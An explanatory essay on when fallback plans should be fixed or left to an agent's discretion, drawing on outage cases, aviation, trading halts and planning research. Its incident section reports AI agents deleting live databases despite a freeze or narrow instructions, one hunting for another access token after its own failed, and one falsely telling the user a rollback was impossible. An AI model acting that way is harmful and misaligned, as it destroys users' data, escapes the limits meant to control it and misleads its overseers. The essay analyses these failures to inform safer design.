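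The fallback can also fail, or make matters worse. If it uses slower storage, the customer's program slows down on a computer that already has problems, and other programs may be competing for the same storage. By the time it runs, the engineers who wrote it will probably have forgotten how it works.

Gabrielson also sees a contradiction in many fallbacks. Amazon didn't need the cache if querying the database directly was more reliable, and it shouldn't have relied on direct queries in an emergency if they were likely to overload the database. This is a good argument against Amazon's fallback, but it doesn't apply to every backup. A backup can be worse in everyday use and still keep working when the main system breaks, as long as the two don't fail for the same reasons. The simple controller in a Simplex system is an example.

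Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable. Where that isn't enough, a service can return an error and let the calling program try again. It can also send out information in advance. For example, Amazon's cloud servers receive security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a short failure in the delivery system doesn't matter. Waymo's blackout marker is similar, because a car that already has the information about the power cut has less need to send a request.

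Gabrielson allows some exceptions. A program on a single machine can make compromises that a large network can't, because its failure affects fewer people. If it runs out of memory, it can often just crash, since the computer is likely to fail soon anyway. A critical program can reserve at startup all the memory it will need. If a large system must have a fallback, its owners should use the fallback as often as possible in normal operation. They might run both methods all the time and choose at random which answer to use. Gabrielson would then call it a failover, since neither method is reserved for emergencies.

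A driverless car needs this last exception because it has to do something when it is travelling at 40 mph, whereas a web server can return an error and leave a gap on the page. An agent halfway through moving a company's records needs it too.

However, regular use wouldn't have caught every failure described here. Robotaxis pull over many times a day to let passengers out, and Cruise's car had no trouble with the manoeuvre. Waymo's staff were already answering requests for confirmation on ordinary days. Regular use shows that a fallback works when one machine needs it, but we learn little from it about what happens when the trigger is wrong or the whole fleet needs help.

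A company has to estimate the largest number of machines that could need the fallback at once, and rehearse with that number. In San Francisco, that would mean simulating a blackout in which every car in the city asks for help while emergency dispatchers call the hotline. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The SFMTA wants the state to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with public agencies on request, and update them as the fleets grow. The city had already had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

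## What has happened when systems or crews had no script or left it?

In July 2025, tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. A "code and action freeze" was in force, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. It deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

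The agent later wrote that some of its queries had come back empty and that it had panicked and run commands without permission. This may not be the real cause, because language models often invent explanations for what they did. The freeze's failure is easier to explain, since the freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still write to the live database.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, as the engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts. If Lemkin had left the recovery to the agent, it might never have tried a rollback.

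### Two deletions in 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes how the coding agent Claude Code destroyed the course platform on 26 February 2026. Grigorev and the agent were using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud equipment and keeps a list of what it has built. Grigorev had left the list on an old computer, so Terraform started building everything again as if nothing existed. Grigorev noticed, stopped the rebuild and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

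The agent deleted some of them with Amazon's command-line tool and then got stuck. It wrote "I cannot do it" and said it would use Terraform's destroy command instead, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". But Grigorev had given it the files from the old computer for comparison, and the agent had replaced Terraform's current list with the old one, which described the live platform. The command therefore removed the servers, the network, the automatic backups and a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

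Grigorev saw the announcement and let the agent go ahead because it seemed logical for Terraform to remove what Terraform had built. Asking for his approval wouldn't have helped much, since he hadn't noticed the swapped list either. The agent had shown better judgement earlier, when it advised keeping the new website's equipment separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

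The second deletion, on 24 April 2026, took nine seconds. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, when it found that its credentials didn't match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete anything in the account. The agent deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live database.

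Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent used an older route, where deletion was immediate. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create.

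### Would an enforced stop have prevented the losses?

An enforced stop would probably have prevented all three losses:

| Incident | Limit the agent was under | What enforced it | A stop that would have worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, 2025 | Change nothing during the freeze | Nothing | Remove write access to the live database |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Delete only the duplicates | Nothing, as deletion protection was off | Turn on deletion protection for the database |
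| PocketOS, 2026 | Run no destructive commands unless asked | A 48-hour delay, but only on the website | Restrict the token to web addresses, or apply the delay everywhere |

None of these stops would have interfered with either agent's work, because the Replit agent was not supposed to change a frozen database and the PocketOS agent had no reason to touch live data.

The wording of PocketOS's rule also left a gap. The agent afterwards quoted an instruction never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request, so it didn't literally break that rule. Whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of lost code. If the agent's token hadn't allowed it to delete volumes, the request would have failed however the agent phrased it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev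 similarly argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block each dangerous command.

The PocketOS agent was already locked out, because its credentials didn't work. It treated this as a fault to fix and looked for other credentials. A lock therefore has to withstand an agent that is trying to get its job done. Deletion protection might not, since anyone with enough access can turn it off from the command line, as Grigorev acknowledges. It would have stopped the Terraform command, but nobody knows whether the agent would then have given up or turned the protection off.

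All three owners eventually got their data back. Amazon found a copy of the DataTalks.Club database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data, but by then Crane had gone back to a three-month-old backup and spent a Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. In both cases the provider had a copy that the agent's command hadn't deleted.

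All three incidents led to new safeguards. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours on every route. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and a script restores his database from backup every night to check that the backup works. Replit's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

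### Forty-five minutes without a stop

People also improvise badly when nothing stops a faulty system. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began using software it had installed over the previous few days, and its system started sending orders it shouldn't have. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that in 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

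The cause was hard to find. A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing the new software, and new orders reactivated old code on that server. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. One attempted repair made the problem worse: they removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then started running the old code too.

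An automatic stop would have worked without any of this information. The system was making an average of about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so a check that compared the shares traded with the shares ordered would have fired almost at once. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to any control that could block orders. At the average rate of loss, a stop after one minute would have kept the total to about $10 million. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advises other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

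The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had such a control two years earlier. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes. According to a joint report that September by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a preset range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The regulators found that the pressure to sell had eased during the pause and that more buyers had come forward.

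Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges after the pause, and a few traded for a penny. The futures price might have turned around without the pause. But a five-second pause does little harm even if it is triggered needlessly, so the exchange could use a sensitive trigger. China's market-wide halts in 2016 lasted at least 15 minutes, which gave investors much more reason to sell before one started.

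The two American cases support a narrow kind of fixed plan. A stop can work before anyone knows what went wrong if stopping is safe and the trigger measures something simple, such as price or the number of shares traded. A stop doesn't fix the fault, so Knight's staff would still have had to find the old code, but they could have done so without losing $10 million a minute.

### A crew that kept half the script

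An aircraft in flight can't pause. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later, the crew landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2010 report, Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting the engines. The three-page checklist put the steps for landing on water near the end, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, got through about a third of it. Much of that third was about restarting the engines, and the pilots had no way of knowing that they were too badly damaged to restart.

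The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity, although the checklist put this step much later. The NTSB judged the early start critical because it kept the aircraft's electrical systems running. This preserved the flight computers' protection against stalling.

Sullenberger improvised the order of the steps and the destination, but nearly everything else the pilots did came from training. He took the controls with the standard words "my aircraft" and called for the checklist. Skiles, who had recently finished training on the A320, read it and worked on the engines while Sullenberger flew and chose where to land. The cabin crew shouted the commands they had practised for an emergency landing. The NTSB credited this teamwork with helping the pilots keep control and make the landing more survivable.

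Leaving the script had drawbacks too. The pilots never reached the step of pressing the ditching button, which closes openings below the waterline, although the fuselage was so damaged that this would hardly have helped. Sullenberger also flew more slowly than intended in the last part of the descent, which contributed to a hard impact. The crew were also lucky that it was daylight, that ferries were close by, and that the plane carried rafts the route didn't require.

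Some pilots who replayed the flight in a simulator got back to LaGuardia airport, but they had turned back the moment the birds hit. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the simulated flight didn't reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave those on board the best chance of survival.

Flight 1549 is good evidence for allowing discretion in a situation the script wasn't written for. Nobody else was relying on the order in which Sullenberger carried out a checklist, whereas at Überlingen the Tupolev's crew left a procedure that the other crew was relying on. The case also suggests writing plans for agents so that each step works separately and the agent can change the order. The server agent could then page an engineer before making the database read-only, if it saw a reason to. After the accident, the NTSB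 recommended checklists for losing both engines at low altitude, so later crews could have a script for part of what this crew worked out for itself.

### Agents on call

Companies are starting to use AI agents as first responders when their software breaks. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents help smaller teams find the causes of faults and fix them faster. Alex Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more cautious in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, saying that Claude is superb at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from coincidences.

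Boris Tane, whose company builds AI agents, wants them to handle every alarm and page a person only for something new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases and then to go badly wrong. An agent that handles many kinds of fault has to be complex, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. He predicts that one day an agent will meet a fault it can't fix, try anyway and make things worse. People called in late will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to counteract the agent while it continues its repairs.

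The deletions of 2026 offer some support for Hochstein's prediction. Tane's plan relies on the agent to notice when it can't handle a situation. Grigorev's agent wrote that it couldn't do the job and then used a more powerful command, and the PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by deleting a volume. Neither asked for help. Abdelwahab thinks that, in general, people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask, while agents tend to keep going. That overestimates people, since Knight's staff also made a bad situation worse, but an agent can try far more repairs before anyone notices.

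A fixed limit on the number of attempts would avoid relying on the agent's view of itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of faults are ordinary and the agent fixes an ordinary fault 60% of the time at each attempt. The other 10% are hard, and each attempt has only a 5% chance of success. If every attempt is independent, the chance that the fault is a hard one after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95^n}{0.1 \times 0.95^n + 0.9 \times 0.4^n}.$$

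This rises from 21% after one failure to 39% after two and 60% after three. A company that removed the agent's write access and paged an engineer after two failures would do so for 23% of faults. Most of those would be ordinary faults that the agent might have fixed on its next try. With a limit of three, the company would page someone for 14% of faults, but the agent would have one more chance to do damage. The lower limit is better if a failed repair can destroy something. Even a limit of one would not have protected PocketOS, because the first attempt deleted the database.

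In Hochstein's scenario, engineers also need a way to freeze the agent so that they don't have to work against it. Once they have cut off its access, they can read what it changed and undo the changes one at a time.

### What incidents can't show

We can't learn from these stories whether agents do better with a locked plan or with discretion. A company has little reason to write about an agent that quietly fixes a server at 3 a.m. or one that follows its fallback plan without trouble. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without knowing how many times agents did similar work safely.

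Disaster counts can mislead if they ignore how often agents improvise or follow a fixed plan. Suppose that in one year the press reports 20 disasters in which agents improvised and five in which they followed a fixed plan. If agents improvised in 100,000 incidents and followed a plan in 5,000, the disaster rate was 0.02% when they improvised and 0.1%, five times as high, when they followed a plan. Even these rates could mislead, because companies may lock their agents into fixed plans mainly in the most dangerous situations.

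It can also be unclear whether an agent was responsible. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

Amazon had a similar dispute over an outage in December 2025. The Decoder relayed a report that the company's coding agent had caused a 13-hour outage by choosing to delete and recreate a system that customers used. Amazon replied that the cause was access controls misconfigured by a person, "not AI", and said the outage affected a single service in one region. Both accounts could be true, because the agent may have made a bad choice that narrower permissions would have blocked, as at PocketOS. Amazon has since required a second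 person to review access to live systems.

Most of the witnesses also have something at stake. Crane was angry with two suppliers, had contacted lawyers, and wrote before anyone knew the data was recoverable. Railway's account also advertises its safety features. Early versions can also persist after corrections appear. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents, records "significant data loss", although Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported within a week that the data had been recovered.

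Incidents are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. The PocketOS deletion alone is enough to show that an agent may search for another key when its own doesn't work. To find out how often agents do this, or whether a locked plan would have done better overall, someone would have to give the same faults to agents with and without the lock.

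## What do experiments show about keeping a plan or revising it?

Since about 1990, researchers have run agents through the same problems under different rules for changing their plans. Much of this work grew out of a philosophical theory of intention. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman argues that people form intentions, instead of deciding what to do as each occasion arises, because deciding takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later projects. Intentions serve these purposes only if people don't keep reconsidering them.

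Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre, and on the way you learn that a string quartet is playing nearby. If you compared the two, you might sensibly choose the quartet. But comparing them takes time, and you may have fitted other plans around the theatre. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to go to the play even though reconsidering would have changed your mind.

People can't deliberate every time about whether to reconsider a plan, so they rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run results. Unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement, they should still reconsider when a change would obviously be worth the trouble. A habit that kept them from doing so would be a version of what Smart called rule worship.

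Bratman conjectures that the designer of a machine is in a different position. On this view, the designer can work out which policy gives the best results over time and build it in, even if the agent will then sometimes keep to a plan when leaving it looks clearly better. This doesn't require anyone to approve of the policy while rejecting its reasoning.

### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. The agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless they meet conditions set by its designer. For example, it might still consider an option that would save a lot of money. They call this exception a filter override, but the agent applies it itself, so it is closer to an escape clause than to an override by a person.

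An agent is cautious when it stops to reconsider its plan and bold when it carries on. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot sent to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer screen. On arrival, Rosie finds that the contrast is turned down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here because turning a knob is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. On another job, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, weighs the options at length and decides that a repair is slightly better. Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube without deliberating, because the repair's small advantage didn't justify the time spent weighing the options.

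No rule for when to reconsider a plan is right in every case. If Rosie reconsiders whenever there might be a saving, it will waste time on old tubes that need replacing anyway, but if it reconsiders less often, it will miss some savings. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that already knew when a change was worthwhile could simply make the change without reconsidering.

Which mistake matters more depends on the agent's surroundings. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. Their cautious agent reconsidered its plan after every step, their bold agent reconsidered only after finishing it, and a third agent was in between. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as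 a share of the points available.

The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time planning that it could have spent moving. In a fast-changing world, the cautious agent did better because it noticed when its target had gone or a better one had appeared. Slow planning also favoured the bold agent, but when planning was quick, the cautious one lost little time by planning more often.

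A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how the two factors combine. Suppose an agent checks its plan every $k$ steps, each check takes as long as $c$ steps, and at each step there is a small probability $q$ that the plan becomes pointless. Checking adds $c/k$ to the time each step takes. When the plan becomes pointless, the agent wastes about $k/2$ steps before it finds out, which adds $qk/2$ per step on average. The total,

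$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{qk}{2},$$

is smallest when $k = \sqrt{2c/q}$. If a check takes as long as one step and the plan has a 2% chance of becoming pointless at each step, the agent should check every 10 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should check every 5 steps, and if checks take four times as long, every 20.

### Can an agent replan too often?

According to this formula, an agent whose checks take no time should check constantly. Good's theorem supports the same conclusion, provided the agent uses what it learns correctly, which agents built on language models may not do.

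Many of these agents write out their reasoning before every action. Davide Paglieri, Bartłomiej Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that agents did worse on long tasks when they planned before every action, and that never planning also limited their performance. They then trained agents to decide when to plan, which helped the agents reach harder goals in Crafter, a survival game similar to a simple Minecraft.

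Constant planning probably hurt in Crafter because an agent that keeps making new plans drops some of them half-finished. Delay can't explain the harm, since the game waits for the player's next move. A server agent could also leave plans half-finished if it restarted a database, began investigating the disk before the restart had finished, and then went back to the database.

The trained agents did even better when they followed plans that people had written. They were free to depart from those plans, so a good plan can help an agent that isn't locked into it.

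### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent that revises its plan has to decide how much to change. Plan repair changes the broken part, while replanning discards the plan and makes a new one. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two using conventional planning software. Their repair program kept more of the old plan than replanning did, and could also be faster. In one of their test domains, where drivers and trucks deliver packages, repair changed 8.9% of the first-step actions in the original plan and replanning changed 66.0%, according to Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*.

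*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) traces the term "stability," meaning how similar the new plan is to the old one, to control theory. Stability matters most when others rely on the old plan. But repair isn't always easier, since Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes as much computation as making a new one.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with travel plans, using language models for two of the three methods. Each case began with an itinerary the traveller had accepted. Then a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable, and the software had to produce a valid new itinerary or report that none existed. In 500 cases one thing went wrong, and 125 of these had no solution because the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available. In another 200 cases, all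 solvable, two or three things went wrong at once.

The replanner used a language model to read the traveller's requirements and a mathematical solver to build a new itinerary, without looking at the old one. The hierarchical repairer used no language model. It treated the trip as a set of tasks and subtasks, replaced the part that had failed, and widened the repair only if that didn't work. The local editor was a language model that could add, replace or delete items in the old itinerary. Yuan and colleagues ran the replanner and the editor with three different models, so the table gives ranges:

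| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replanning | 84.6–97.0% | 65% | 84.0–93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 67.0–88.6% | 92–93% | 67.0–75.5% | 86–87% |

With one disruption, the best replanner and the repairer succeeded about equally often, solving 485 and 484 cases. But the replanner changed between six and seven items on average, while the repairer changed exactly one each time it succeeded. A traveller using the replanner would have had to cancel several bookings that were still good. With several disruptions at once, the best replanner solved 186 of 200 cases and the repairer 178. The replanners using the two weaker models did worse than the repairer.

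The figures for how much of the itinerary each method kept include only the cases it solved, so a method could look better by failing on the hard ones. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues compared the best replanner with the repairer on the 346 single-disruption cases that both solved, and found about the same gap.

However, the 57–65% figure comes from a replanner that had no instruction to keep anything. One that preferred itineraries close to the old one might keep much more. The three methods also differed in how many options they could consider and how many attempts they had, and Yuan and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the choice between repair and replanning.

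Two smaller results matter for emergencies. In the 200 harder cases, the repairer typically took 2.3 seconds, but 12 times it reached its five-minute limit without an answer. Some methods were also poor at recognising impossible trips. The replanner running on DeepSeek's model correctly reported only 85 of the 125, while the repairer reported all 125. An agent that can't tell when its task has become impossible is a poor choice for deciding when to start its fallback plan.

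### A price on changing the plan

Tewari offers a theory of when it is best for an agent to repair its plan, replan, or abandon the goal, which may mean handing the problem to a person. Let $d$ be the damage, the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to recheck, including the broken actions and every action that depends on them. Let $s$ be the penalty for each change to the plan, which represents the trouble the change causes for people or other agents who rely on the plan.

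In the paper's baseline example, the plan has 30 actions left. Replanning takes effort worth 3 and makes 24 changes. Repair takes effort worth $6d^{1.2}$, gives a plan that is worse than a fresh one by $8d^{1.5}$, and makes $7.5d$ changes. Repair is therefore better when

$$6d^{1.2} + 8d^{1.5} + 7.5sd < 3 + 24s.$$

If nobody relies on the plan ($s = 0$), repair is better than replanning until $d$ reaches about 0.32. At $s = 0.25$, the threshold is about 0.65. Once $s$ passes about 0.67, repair is better however bad the damage is.

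The agent may also do better to hand the task over to a person. Suppose finishing with the best available plan is worth 40 and handing over is worth 30. At $s = 0.5$, replanning subtracts a total of 15 and leaves 25, which is less than handing over is worth, so the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan if $d$ is below about 0.64 and hand over otherwise. So if many people rely on the old plan and the damage is severe, the right response may be simply to hand over, which is how many fallback plans end.

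The damage also depends on how the actions are connected. In a plan of 30 actions where each depends on the one before, a failure puts the failed action and every later one in doubt. With $s = 0$, the agent should replan if one of the first 21 actions fails and repair if one of the last nine does. If the same 30 actions form three separate chains of ten, it should replan only when the first action in a chain fails. These figures assume the agent can't find a substitute for the failed action. If it can, the later actions may still work and the damage is smaller.

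When disruptions keep coming, the best policy in the model is to tolerate small faults, because every revision carries a penalty. The model also assumes that a plan becomes harder to work with each time the agent repairs it, which Tewari calls patch debt, so after enough repairs the agent should start again.

### If new plans were free

Language models are making new plans easier to produce. In Yuan and colleagues' single-disruption cases, the replanner used about 1,000 to 1,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per case. The local editor used about 19,000 to 24,000, although it changed far less.

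Tewari sets the cost of replanning to zero, which removes the 3 from the right-hand side in the baseline example. If $s$ is also zero, the agent should replan after any damage. At $s = 0.25$, it should still repair the plan until $d$ reaches about 0.48. So when replanning has no cost, the only reason to keep a damaged plan is that others rely on it. A company whose agents replan easily would have to charge them for each change to stop them from repeatedly disrupting others' arrangements.

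This conclusion follows because the model defines successful replanning as always producing the best plan available. An agent that can replan without using any resources therefore has no reason of its own to keep a worse plan. A principal may doubt that the new plan is the best available, or even that it is safe. *Learning When to Plan* gives some support to that doubt, because its agents did worse when they planned before every action.

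In an appendix, Tewari models replanning that can fail. Suppose replanning carries no penalty and $s = 0$, but one new plan in five fails and the agent has to hand over. The expected loss is $0.2 \times (40 - 30) = 2$, so repair is better until $d$ reaches about 0.24, provided repairs always work. This example still assumes that failure is fairly harmless, but at PocketOS the agent's improvised fix deleted the live database. If one new plan in five led to a loss of 100, the expected loss from replanning would be 20, compared with a loss of 14 from repair when the whole plan is damaged. The principal would then have a strong reason to forbid replanning even if nobody relied on the old plan.

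Tewari tested the theory on thousands of randomly generated examples, with about 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model, and found no violations. These tests show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real agents' costs follow the assumed curves. Tewari ran no new experiments on working agents. The paper compares the model with the results from Fox and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues only in broad terms, without fitting any numbers. It also discloses that Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

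### From free agents to locked ones

Most of the agents in these experiments were free to revise their plans. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent came closest to being locked, since it stuck to each plan until the plan was finished, but it could then choose any new plan. The worst that could happen in Tileworld was a low score, and the travel software couldn't do lasting damage either. Comparing agents by points or valid itineraries leaves out the rare disasters that locks are mainly meant to prevent.

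The results are more useful for estimating what an agent would lose by being locked into a plan. It loses more when the world changes quickly and when the plan takes longer. In the example where the best interval between checks was 10 steps, a three-step fallback, such as making a database read-only and paging an engineer, would be over before the agent had any reason to reconsider it. Locking the agent into a 30-step recovery would be much riskier, because the situation could change several times before the end.

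The faster an agent can think, the less time a principal saves by locking it into a fallback plan. If the agent can assess a fault in two seconds, saving time is a weak reason for the lock, and the case for it depends more on whether the principal distrusts the agent's judgement and whether others rely on the plan.

A principal could also limit how much of the plan the agent may change. Of the 375 solvable trips with one disruption, Yuan and colleagues' repairer fixed 359 by changing a single item. A rule that allowed one change and required a person's approval for more would have delayed or blocked very few of these repairs. It would have been too strict when several things went wrong at once, because successful repairs then changed more than two items on average. The right limit could be different for a server agent, since a single change can delete a database. A principal would need to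 restrict which steps the agent may change as well as how many.

To separate the effect of the lock from the effect of the plan, a test would have to give the same faults to agents locked into a plan, agents with the same plan but free to leave it, and agents with no plan. Some of the faults should be ones the plan's writers had never seen, or the results would mostly reflect how well they had guessed the test. The researchers would have to record whether each agent fixed the fault and how much damage it did. They would also need thousands of trials to catch the rarest failures.
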